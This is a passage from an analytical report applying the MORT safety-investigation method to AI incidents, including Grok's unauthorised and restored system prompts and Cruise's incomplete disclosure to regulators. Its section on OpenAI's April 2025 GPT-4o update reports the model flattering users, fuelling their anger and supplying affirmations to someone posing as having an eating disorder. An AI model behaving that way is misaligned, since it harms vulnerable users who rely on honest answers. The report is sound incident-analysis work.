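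The hazard (SB1) and the target (SB3) have their own boxes, and an investigator who looks only at safeguards can easily miss the questions in them. Under SB1, the investigator checks whether the harmful flow was a working part or product of the system. The chatbot's answer was one, because answering questions is the chatbot's purpose. The developer could not just remove the flow, so the investigator next asks whether the developer could have diverted it, perhaps by passing questions about medicines to a pharmacist. Under SB3, the investigator asks whether the target, here the user, could have taken evasive action. The user could have called a doctor but had no reason to think the answer was wrong. If diversion or evasion was impractical, an appropriate level of management should have accepted that risk.

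### Does harmful advice flow like energy?

Like energy in MORT, a model's advice has a source and a path, and it does no harm if a barrier stops it. But the two differ in several ways, some of which would affect an investigator's conclusions.

A falling brick is dangerous to anyone beneath it, whereas a chatbot's wrong medical answer would be dangerous to a heart patient and harmless to a cardiologist who recognises the mistake. Because the danger depends on who reads the answer, safeguards that check only the output will block some harmless answers and pass some dangerous ones, however well they work. An investigator should ask what the developer knew, or could reasonably have found out, about the person asking.

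Advice can also keep causing harm long after the chatbot gives it. The brick's energy is spent when it lands, but a user can post the chatbot's answer on a forum, where thousands of people may read it years later and no barrier inside the product can protect them.

The user also made a decision between getting the answer and having the stroke. MORT can handle this by breaking the accident into two transfers, one in which wrong advice reaches the user and one in which the missing medicine harms the user's body. The missing medicine fits the "harmful environmental condition" half of Knox and Eicher's definition, though it isn't a flow of energy. That phrase allows MORT to cover many harms in which something necessary is absent, such as oxygen in a tank.

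If an investigator can call anything a harmful condition, though, the definition no longer rules anything out. A better test is whether naming the condition helps locate a barrier. In the chatbot case it does, because the investigator then looks for points where someone could have noticed that the user had stopped taking the medicine. A pharmacy's refill reminder might have been one. The developer does not control the pharmacy, but could have told the user to speak to a pharmacist first.

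Sklet's definition leaves out energy and treats a barrier as any physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or limit undesired events or accidents. The four positions remain useful under this definition, and analysts don't have to treat text as a form of energy. This is probably the better way to use MORT for AI.

The target is a harder problem when the person harmed is not the user. Suppose the user had asked about a parent's medicine instead, and the parent had the stroke. The parent is the target but never saw the chatbot or the notice. MORT allows for people who have no role in operating the system, and the investigator checks whether protecting them was practicable. The notice was not a barrier on the target here, because it could reach the parent only through the user.

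Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to identify an individual target. Suppose 100,000 people with a heart condition use the chatbot, and its advice raises their yearly risk of a stroke from 1% to 1.1%. About 1,100 of them would have a stroke each year instead of 1,000, but nobody could say which 100 the chatbot caused, since each patient might have had a stroke anyway. MORT cannot be used to discover this harm, because Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis works backwards from a particular loss. Somebody first has to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot. An investigator can then treat the whole group as the target and examine the barriers as usual.

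### When every part works as designed

*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how a system's parts interact and cannot be found by inspecting the parts separately. On this view, a search for failed barriers can miss the cause of an accident, because the accident may have happened without any barrier failing. A perfectly reliable system can also do the wrong thing, and Leveson's *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* questions common assumptions about what causes accidents and how safety relates to reliability.

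In a hypothetical case, a shop's chatbot automatically grants small refunds. Its payment provider uses another AI system, which freezes any account that receives four refunds in a week because this often indicates fraud. After a faulty delivery, honest customers ask for several refunds each and lose access to their money, even though both systems have done what their developers intended. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* likewise notes that two planned processes can interact to produce an outcome nobody wanted.

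Leveson's alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a problem of control, as Yang and Haugen summarise it. An organisation needs safety constraints, which are limits on what the system may do, and a hierarchy of people and machines to enforce them. Each controller acts on its own picture of the process it controls. An accident can happen because a constraint was missing or inadequately enforced, or because a controller's picture was wrong. In the refund example, the fraud detector's picture equates repeated refunds with fraud and omits the faulty delivery.

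CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the investigation method that follows from STAMP. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) proposed using it on AI incidents. They started with 100 entries from the AI Incident Database that involved tangible harm or a near miss, and found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards.

The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly from mobile systems. A common cause was a failure to keep a minimum distance. People also lost their freedom, income or benefits, mostly because of decision-support tools in courts, workplaces and social services. Walsh and Schulker concluded that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI, though the unsafe actions behind them might be. This is mildly encouraging for MORT, whose chart was built for hazards such as a moving vehicle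 that gets too close to someone, though not for harms such as a wrongly refused benefit.

They then applied CAST to an algorithm that a health system used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It worked as follows:

1. **Assemble the basic facts.** The programme had few places. Developers trained a model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile entered automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that other Black patients who needed the programme had been left out.
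2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows patients, doctors, administrators, engineers and the algorithm, with arrows for the decisions and information that passed between them.
3. **Examine each part's role in the loss.** Engineers chose costs as the measure of need, partly because they had no better measure and knew little about the medical and social context. Administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see. Doctors trusted its scores, and their own decisions showed a similar bias.
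4. **Find flaws in the structure as a whole.** Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on how the model was performing. Administrators and doctors also had knowledge that could have improved its design.
5. **Recommend improvements.** These included involving medical experts in the design, predicting a different measure such as the number of active chronic conditions, publishing anonymised results, and trying other ways to divide decisions between doctors and the model.

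The model predicted costs, as its developers had trained it to do, but some groups use less medical care than they need, so their past costs understate how ill they are. An investigator who looked only for a broken safeguard could easily miss this problem. The harm also came from care that people did not receive, and it was delayed and spread across many patients.

However, the case is weaker evidence against MORT than it first appears. The doctors' evaluations were a barrier of sorts, and they failed because the doctors shared the model's bias. An investigator could also mark the lack of feedback as a fault in monitoring (SD1) and the choice of costs as a fault in the hazard analysis (MB3). CAST did not uncover the harm, since the later analysis had already revealed the disparity. Walsh and Schulker showed that CAST can organise a good explanation of a known AI failure, but they did not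 compare it with MORT or any other method, so they did not show that it finds causes other methods would miss.

MORT also covers interactions more fully than the barrier model alone would suggest. Knox and Eicher expect most accidents to have several causes, and describe errors in planning and operation that leave an organisation unable to adjust to change. One question under supervision (SD5) is whether departments coordinated adequately when an accident involved more than one of them. In the refund example, the investigator could extend this question to the shop and its payment provider, and would find that nobody had discussed what would happen when honest customers asked for several refunds.

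A barrier that was "not provided" explains an accident only if a competent hazard analysis would have identified the need for it beforehand. With hindsight, an investigator can always think of something that would have prevented the harm. The fraud detector, for example, could have waited for a person to confirm each freeze, so an investigator could list the missing confirmation as a barrier that nobody provided. No accident could disprove the claim that every accident involves an inadequate barrier, because Knox and Eicher include inadequate barriers in their definition of an accident.

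By that test, Leveson's objection is partly right. MORT can record that coordination was poor or that a hazard analysis was inadequate, but its fixed chart can't show how a particular chatbot and fraud detector affected each other, as a CAST diagram can. But MORT's ready-made questions cover things that a CAST team could leave out of its diagram, such as whether supervisors had enough time to examine the work.

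Investigators can use STAMP and MORT together. Yang and Haugen use STAMP to look for reasons why barriers fail. They also cite an earlier comparison of accident theories that found them complementary, though it did not include STAMP. For an AI incident, it would make sense to draw the control structure first and then analyze each weak point with the MORT chart. It is not known whether this produces better findings than either method alone. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* notes that few studies have compared how useful such methods are.

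### Limiting the harm afterwards

Knox and Eicher divide amelioration (SA2), the response after an accident, into preventing a second accident, emergency action, rescue, medical services, rehabilitation, and relations with employees, officials and the public. For the first three, the investigator judges the plan separately from how well people carried it out. A good outcome is not enough if it was luck, because Knox and Eicher also ask whether the organisation had planned its response in advance and given it enough resources.

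In the chatbot case, preventing a second accident would mean turning on the filter in the phone app, or withdrawing the app until the filter worked. The developer could also search its records for other users who had received similar advice and warn them. A factory usually cannot find people who are in danger but not yet hurt in a comparable way. The search would intrude on users' privacy, and it is possible only if the developer kept the conversations, so the developer should decide whether to allow it in a plan written before anything goes wrong.

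A robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows how the response to a crash can cause further injury and how a company can fail to tell officials about it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and published the firm's report in January 2024. An accompanying technical review by the engineering firm Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

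Pulling over after a collision normally counts as amelioration because it gets the car out of traffic. Here it caused what Knox and Eicher would call a second accident. Leveson's approach explains this part of the case well, because the software carried out a planned response based on an incorrect assessment of the situation. A MORT investigator would reach it by asking whether people had taken adequate steps to prevent a second accident, but would have to extend that question to a machine, since Knox and Eicher had people at the scene in mind.

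Cruise also failed to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that the employees who met regulators the next day already knew about the dragging. They planned to show a video of the whole accident rather than describe it. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and the employees did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision, and the company gave journalists an account that omitted the dragging.

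Playing a video does not inform officials if nobody checks that they have seen the most important part. The MORT box for telling officials would be red even if the connection had been the only problem, because a sound plan would have required someone to state the main facts in words. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to the government and the public. Most of these are management factors, which an investigator would examine under the M branch.

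California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise was paying for, did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The written report had left out the dragging. A MORT investigator can mark the box red without deciding what anyone intended, because officials did not receive the facts either way. Intent does matter for the remedy, since a better communications plan would do little to stop people who meant to mislead.

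## Who owns a safeguard and keeps it working

In the invented chatbot case, nobody had set up the output filter in the phone app. An investigator who asks who owned the filter could get several true answers. A vice-president runs the app and everything in it, a safety team wrote the filter, and an engineer tests it every Monday, but only on the website. The head of the app team earns a bonus for attracting new users and has never seen a figure for how well the filter works.

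MORT has a separate box for each of these kinds of ownership, so an investigator can find out which one was missing.

### Four meanings of ownership

The "line" is the chain of people who do an organisation's main work. Under line responsibility (MA2-a2), Knox and Eicher ask whether there is a clear written statement of the safety responsibility of everyone in that chain, from the top individual down to the foreman and the individual employee. They also ask whether people throughout the organisation have received the statement, understand it and act on it.

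Staff departments support the line without running it. Knox and Eicher's examples under staff functions (MA2-a3) include safety, training, engineering and purchasing. An AI developer might have a safety research team, a security team and lawyers. These teams can often advise or test but have no authority to change a product. If everyone thinks the safety team owns the filter, the people with authority over the app may not feel obliged to install it.

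Accountability (MA2-a9) means that line managers answer for the safety functions under them, and that someone can measure how well they do. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. A manager whose bonus shrinks with every reported filter failure has the same incentive not to report them. It would be safer to measure how many planned checks the team carried out, or how many deliberately planted dangerous answers the filter caught.

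The chart uses the same questions for maintenance (SD3) and inspection (SD4). The investigator checks whether the plan covered everything that needed upkeep, whether managers knew what it left out, and whether the checks were frequent enough to catch unwanted changes. Someone should also have kept a log where the equipment operates, like the tag on a fire extinguisher. The investigator also asks whether the maintenance itself caused a failure, which is particularly relevant to software because maintaining software usually means changing it.

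A filter needs maintenance because the model behind it, the app around it and the requests users send all change. At the same workshop, the engineer Missy Cummings called AI maintenance a major and often overlooked risk. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, similarly argue that estimates of a component's reliability tend to assume proper maintenance, which organisations neither value enough nor include in their risk models. They also count discipline as maintenance, such as continuing to follow a procedure when it seems unnecessary.

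### Questions for a developer

Four more boxes deal with ways a safeguard can lose its owner or change without the owner knowing. They cover handover between supervisors (SD5-a3), coordination between departments (SD5-c4), budget (MA2-a7) and configuration control (MB3-b17), which means tracking which version of everything is in use.

The questions in the table adapt Knox and Eicher's to AI, and the documents are ones that a developer could plausibly have.

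| Box | Question for the developer | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Line responsibility (MA2-a2) | Who was responsible for this safeguard at each level, from the chief executive to the engineer, and did they all know it? | A register of safeguards and their owners |
| Staff functions (MA2-a3) | Which supporting teams had to advise on the safeguard or test it, and could they stop a change? | The teams' written duties |
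| Accountability (MA2-a9) | How did the responsible manager's last performance review take account of the safeguard's condition? | The manager's objectives and review |
| Maintenance and inspection (SD3, SD4) | Who last checked the safeguard in every product that uses it, and what did they find? | The test schedule and log |
| Handover (SD5-a3) | When the responsible manager last changed, what did the old one tell the new one about known weaknesses? | A handover note |
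| Coordination (SD5-c4) | Which supervisor made sure that every affected team knew about the change? | The change request, with each team's reply |
| Budget (MA2-a7) | How much staff time and computing power did each team have for the safeguard's upkeep? | Budgets and staffing plans |
| Configuration control (MB3-b17) | Exactly which model, code and instructions were running when the harm occurred, and who approved each change to them? | The version history and deployment records |

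Knox and Eicher consider the budgets of other groups with safety duties as well as the safety group's. The developer might have given the safety team plenty of money to write the filter but given the app team no time to install it. They assign coordination to the first-line supervisor and write that it "should not be left to work level personnel". An engineer who messages a friend on another team may solve today's problem, but the arrangement ends when either of them leaves.

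### Grok's unreviewed change in May 2025

Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Its failures in 2025 are a useful test of these boxes because xAI published explanations of what went wrong.

Both failures involved the system prompt, the written instructions that the company gives the chatbot before it reads a user's post. A system prompt can be a safeguard, since it may list what the model should refuse, but a bad one can also create the hazard.

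In May, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one circumvented it. The company announced three fixes:

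- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

VentureBeat noted that xAI did not disclose who was responsible, exactly what changed, or how the change got past the approval process. The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok's reply to a user. An investigator should not treat a chatbot's account of its maker's internal affairs as evidence, although xAI's second fix implies that the person responsible worked at xAI.

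### Why "an employee did it" is not enough

Even if an employee did break the rules, under Knox and Eicher's rule on "unsafe acts" investigators first examine the hazard analysis, the supervision and the review of procedures.

An adequate hazard analysis would have considered that someone might change the prompt without permission. MORT covers this possibility under MB3, where the analyst asks whether the organisation anticipated deliberate errors and "other acts of malevolence" and tried to prevent them or reduce their effect. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored some sources. The company therefore knew of the hazard by May, but it is unclear what it did about it in the three months between.

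To assess supervision, the investigator would ask who could change the prompt, whether anyone received an alert at 3:15 a.m., and how long the altered prompt stayed in place. xAI's statement gives the time of the change but not when it was reversed.

By xAI's own account, the procedure for reviewing changes was inadequate, since one person could apparently get around it. That alone fails Knox and Eicher's test. Punishing the employee would not repair the procedure, though the employee may still deserve it, and the manual has a question about whether supervisors disciplined people who wilfully and habitually ignored the rules.

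Suppose 50 people can change a prompt without approval, and each has a 1% chance of misusing that access in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one unauthorised change is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Dismissing one culprit and leaving the other 49 with the same access lowers that chance only to 38.9%. The dismissal may deter some of the others, but software that rejects any change without a second person's approval should do far more, because a culprit would then need an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

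### The old instructions that returned in July

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) and House of Representatives wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Grok's posts also harmed bystanders. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a post in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and tagged an account that appears to have no connection with her.

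Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to "upstream" code, which feeds into the chatbot, unexpectedly restored instructions that xAI had stopped using. They included instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

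xAI deserves some credit for its technical investigation. Staff ran experiments that removed parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible, then deleted the old code and rebuilt the system around it. One maintenance question is whether a failed item undergoes analysis for the cause of its failure, and here it did. But the explanation ends with the text and the code. A MORT investigator would go on to ask why retired instructions were still in a place where an update could activate them, and whose job it was to remove them.

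The May fixes do not seem to have covered this route. xAI had promised that employees would not be able to modify the prompt without review, but in July the instructions arrived through a change to other code. Publishing a prompt also helps only if the published text matches everything the model receives. Knox and Eicher recommend following a change from a part to the component and subsystem that contain it, until the reviewer reaches a level where nothing has changed. For Grok, someone could have compared the full instructions reaching the model before and after the update, which would have made the returning lines easy to see.

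An investigator should also check whether xAI found the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI made this change deliberately, days before the accidental one. The two changes may have reinforced each other. xAI could test this by running Grok with each set of instructions alone and then with both.

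In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, answered a group of House members. According to Jewish Insider, Lim called the failure "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the underlying model had not changed. Lim added that the company does "extensive evaluations" before any Grok update and had since added more testing before release.

If xAI evaluates every update, either its tests missed this fault or someone released the update without them. The fault appeared repeatedly, so missing it would be harder to excuse than missing a very rare one. If one reply in 100 was extremist, a test of 500 replies would have had a 99.3% chance of catching at least one. The test would have needed to include hostile threads, though, because the instructions made Grok copy the tone of the posts around it, and polite questions alone might not have revealed the fault.

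xAI wrote that it noticed the bad responses on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so Grok apparently kept running for around three hours or more after staff noticed. It is unclear whether the promised monitoring team existed by then, or whether its members had the authority to switch the chatbot off.

### Colouring the boxes

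The public record supports four red marks across the two incidents and leaves everything else blue.

| Box | May | July | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line responsibility (MA2-a2) | Blue | Blue | xAI's explanations do not identify a responsible manager |
| Staff functions (MA2-a3) | Blue | Blue | The monitoring team's duties and authority are unclear |
| Accountability (MA2-a9) | Blue | Blue | There is no public evidence of how xAI measured its managers |
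| Maintenance (SD3) | Blue | Red | Retired instructions stayed where an update could activate them |
| Inspection (SD4) | Blue | Red | Tests either missed a frequent fault or did not take place |
| Handover (SD5-a3) | Blue | Blue | It is unclear whether the people in charge had recently changed |
| Coordination (SD5-c4) | Blue | Blue | It is unclear whether more than one team was involved |
| Budget (MA2-a7) | Blue | Blue | There is no public evidence of money or staff time for upkeep |
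| Configuration control (MB3-b17) | Red | Red | Instructions reached Grok without review in May and without anyone intending it in July |

The red marks are based on xAI's own standards. The company required a review of prompt changes, had stopped using the old instructions and told lawmakers that it evaluates updates before release. The links to the harm are also fairly direct. For example, if someone had deleted the old instructions, the July update could not have brought them back.

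Most of the blue boxes are about management. The members of Congress who wrote to Musk in July tried to fill in some of them by asking what checks xAI had added after May and whether each update had followed the usual process. But they asked about an update on July 4, and xAI dates the faulty one to July 7. A company could answer that question accurately without mentioning the update that caused the trouble. An investigator would do better to ask for every change that was live when the harm occurred.

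OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records another investigation of Grok in March 2026. This alone is not enough to conclude that the 2025 fixes had failed, because the cause may have been different.

### Does MORT need a bureaucracy?

The ILO Encyclopaedia's objection that MORT best suits bureaucracies has some force here, because AI developers reorganise often and a written list of responsibilities can be out of date within months. An investigator who rates a developer less than adequate (LTA) for an outdated list might be faulting it for not being organised like a 1970s nuclear contractor.

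xAI shows how quickly the lines can move. It had taken over X by the time of the May incident. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025) reports that Lim replaced Robert Keele in early August, between the July failure and the reply to lawmakers. In early 2026 Senator Van Hollen (2026) and other senators asked the Pentagon how it would handle its Grok data now that SpaceX had acquired xAI.

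Nothing suggests that the change of lawyer caused any problem, and Lim had worked at xAI since late 2024. But frequent changes make the handover box more important than it would be in a stable bureaucracy, which could survive for longer without good handovers. Suppose a developer has 40 safeguards with one owner each, and a fifth of its staff change jobs every year. About eight safeguards will lose their owner each year, and unless someone arranges a handover, the developer may not notice that a safeguard has no owner until it fails.

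The objection is stronger for supervisors. MORT relies heavily on a foreman who assigns a task, briefs the crew and watches for hazards. An AI engineer may write a change, get a colleague to approve it and release it the same afternoon. A technical lead, the reviewer and the engineer on call might each do part of the foreman's job. The investigator has to find out who did which part before using the supervision questions. Otherwise, the investigator will mark boxes red for a job that nobody at the company was supposed to have.

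Configuration control, on the other hand, suits software companies well. Common tools record who changed each line of code, when, and who approved it, so even a small developer can have better records than a large factory did in 1973. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, so expecting that process to work does not impose new bureaucracy.

A sensible compromise is to judge whether people know their responsibilities and be flexible about the paperwork. The investigator could separately ask an engineer, a manager and a member of the safety team who would repair a particular filter if it stopped working tonight. If all three name the same person, and that person agrees, line responsibility is probably adequate even if the only document is one line in a shared file. Three different names would suggest a problem, even if the organisation chart is clear. This departs a little from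 Knox and Eicher, who want a written statement, but it keeps their requirement that people understand their responsibilities and act on them.

### Safety teams and outside auditors

Some experts want developers to put one senior person in charge of safety. At the National Academies workshop, Cummings argued for a chief AI officer in every organisation whose AI could cause harm. Kroll and colleagues also favour dedicated high-level safety roles, and criticise technical approaches that shift responsibility for safety to front-line developers or customers. A senior officer would help only if they had enough authority over the products. Otherwise, the role is just another advisory one, and product managers may feel that safety is no longer their concern.

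The latest attempt to assign responsibility in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, though other accounts name xAI's parent, SpaceX, instead of xAI. The commitments are voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

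The accord had no dates at first. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December and set a deadline for hiring auditors. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, each company has until December 31 to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the date. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

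In MORT terms, the internal team is a staff function, and the board is at the top of line management. The auditor belongs under technical information systems (SD1), where Knox and Eicher ask whether audits were "truly independent". Because the companies hire their own auditors, an investigator would ask who can dismiss them and whether their reports go straight to the board. Outside audits could still be a real improvement, since most of the developers that Stelling and colleagues scored had not committed even to internal audits.

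The four layers still leave a gap in middle management. A monitoring team can discover that a filter is off and an auditor can report it, but a particular product manager needs to be responsible for getting it switched back on, and needs the staff and time to do so. A company could meet the December deadline without deciding which manager is responsible.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January, after the companies have to hire their auditors. The auditors may therefore have to begin with each company's own rules. At SpaceX, they could start with the promises xAI made about Grok in May 2025 and find out who is now responsible for keeping them.

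## Launch decisions and readiness reviews

xAI told lawmakers that it evaluates every Grok update before release, yet the faulty July update went live. To find out how, a MORT investigator would turn to operational readiness (SD2), which covers whether everything was fit to start, and to the hazard analysis process (MB3), which covers the planning that should come earlier.

### Fit to start

Knox and Eicher divide a system into equipment, procedures and people, and all three have to be ready. For a chatbot, the equipment is the model and the software around it. The procedures include the rules for launching, monitoring and withdrawing the chatbot, and the people are those who have to follow them. Even if the model passed every test, the chatbot would not be ready if nobody on duty at the weekend knew how to withdraw it.

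The investigator first works out whether the equipment, procedures or people fell short, then uses the rest of the chart to find out why. Knox and Eicher also treat earlier work, such as design and testing, as a process with its own equipment, procedures and people, so an investigator can ask whether a test team was ready to test.

Robert Nertney, who had helped Johnson try out the tree in Idaho, turned this idea into a method. *Occupancy-use readiness manual* (Nertney, Clark and Eicher, 1975) sets it out in 40 pages. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, organisations use the method when developing a new industrial system or modifying an existing one. The system is ready only if its hardware, personnel and procedures have the necessary barriers and controls in place at start-up. The method covers modifications, which matters for AI because most launches are updates to something people already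 use.

Knox and Eicher condense the check into five questions (SD2-a1):

1. Did the organisation require a readiness review?
2. Were the criteria for deciding readiness adequate?
3. Did people follow the required procedure?
4. Did the people who made the decision have enough skill and experience?
5. Did someone follow up the review's action items, and had people resolved all of them before work began?

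A company that skipped its readiness review needs to enforce its rules, but one that carried out the review faithfully with the wrong criteria needs to change the criteria, because stricter enforcement would only repeat the mistake.

The fifth question is very demanding for AI developers because every large language model has known weaknesses at launch, such as sometimes inventing facts. A developer that had to resolve all of them could never release anything. A fairer test would be whether someone had fixed each open item or compared it with a limit the company had already set. Whether launching with an unresolved item counts as an assumed risk depends on who accepted it and how.

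Another question under SD2 is whether the actual arrangement of a facility matched its latest drawings and specifications. For an AI developer, this means checking that the system tested was the one that went live. In the invented chatbot case, the filter was running on the website but not in the phone app, so even a perfect test on the website would not have shown whether the app was ready.

### Planning before the review

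A readiness review comes late, when a team has usually finished its work and wants to launch. Five boxes under MB3 cover planning that should make the launch decision easier.

**Tolerable risks (MB3-b1).** Knox and Eicher ask whether the organisation has defined its goals and tolerable risks for both safety and performance, and resolved any conflicts between them. A chatbot developer might want its product to be enjoyable to use and also to tell users when they are wrong. If the developer waits for the test results before setting a limit on risk, it will be tempted to choose one that the product meets.

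**Change analysis (MB3-c4).** The analyst compares the system before and after a change to look for new risks. Knox and Eicher expect some changes to need a "counterchange", an adjustment elsewhere that keeps the system safe. A developer that gives a chatbot a memory of past conversations might need to add tests that last weeks instead of minutes.

**Required alternatives (MB3-c7).** Managers should have to compare competing solutions before they choose. If they consider only launching or not launching, caution can look like a bigger sacrifice than it is, because they overlook less drastic options such as a longer trial.

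**Order of preference (MB3-c8).** Knox and Eicher rank safety measures in seven steps. The examples for a chatbot that might give dangerous medical advice are illustrations:

1. Design: train the model to give safer answers.
2. Safety devices: add a filter that blocks dangerous ones.
3. Warning devices: show a notice telling users to consult a doctor.
4. Human factors review: find out whether people read the notice and understand it.
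5. Procedures: require staff to read complaints every day.
6. Personnel: choose and train staff who can recognise a dangerous answer.
7. Acceptance of the risk that remains.

Acceptance comes last, after managers have considered the other six. A company that went straight from a test result to accepting the risk would fail this question even if the risk turned out to be small.

**Independent review (MB3-b16).** Independent reviewers should examine safety at points fixed in advance, and the organisation should document its trade-offs. Fixing the points early prevents a hurried team from deciding that a launch doesn't need a review. Knox and Eicher also want the reviewers' technical competence to match the technology, so eminent reviewers who don't understand how a model is trained would not be enough.

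### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is a good case for these questions because the company published an unusually frank account of its launch decision. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them against their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

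Some replies were potentially dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, then on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

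#### How the fault got into the model

OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its answers with several "reward signals" and making highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

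*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two post-mortems, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. This finding about design explains how the model became sycophantic but not why OpenAI launched it. An investigator would also need the longer post-mortem, the only one that describes the launch decision.

#### What the tests showed

OpenAI used three main sources of evidence about how the new model behaved:

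- **Offline tests.** Staff ran the model on prepared sets of questions before releasing it to users. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- **A user trial.** A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, in which a company compares how people respond to two versions. Those who tried it seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Experienced OpenAI staff talked to the model at length. Some thought it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

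OpenAI also runs safety tests that can block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, though staff also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

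The user trial was particularly poor at revealing this fault, because a flattering model is likely to please the people whose approval the trial measures. Averages also hide rare harms, so approval from most users can't settle whether a few will be harmed. As a hypothetical example, suppose the new version raises the share of replies users like from 80% to 85% but encourages one user in 5,000 to do something dangerous. In a trial of 10,000 people, only two would be affected, and they might like the reply too. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so about 100,000 of them would get dangerous encouragement.

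OpenAI then had to weigh the good results against the testers' doubts. It launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

#### Colouring the launch decision

The table sets OpenAI's account against the MORT questions. The colours are an illustration and do not come from OpenAI or the MORT literature.

| Question | What OpenAI reported | Mark |
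|---|---|---|
| Was a review required? (SD2-b1) | Every candidate model goes through a deployment process | Green |
| Were the criteria adequate? (SD2-b2) | No launch test tracked sycophancy, and faults in behaviour did not formally block a launch | Red |
| Did people follow the procedure? (SD2-b3) | Offline tests, expert testing and a user trial all took place | Green |
| Were the deciders competent? (SD2-b4) | "We" decided, with no names or roles | Blue |
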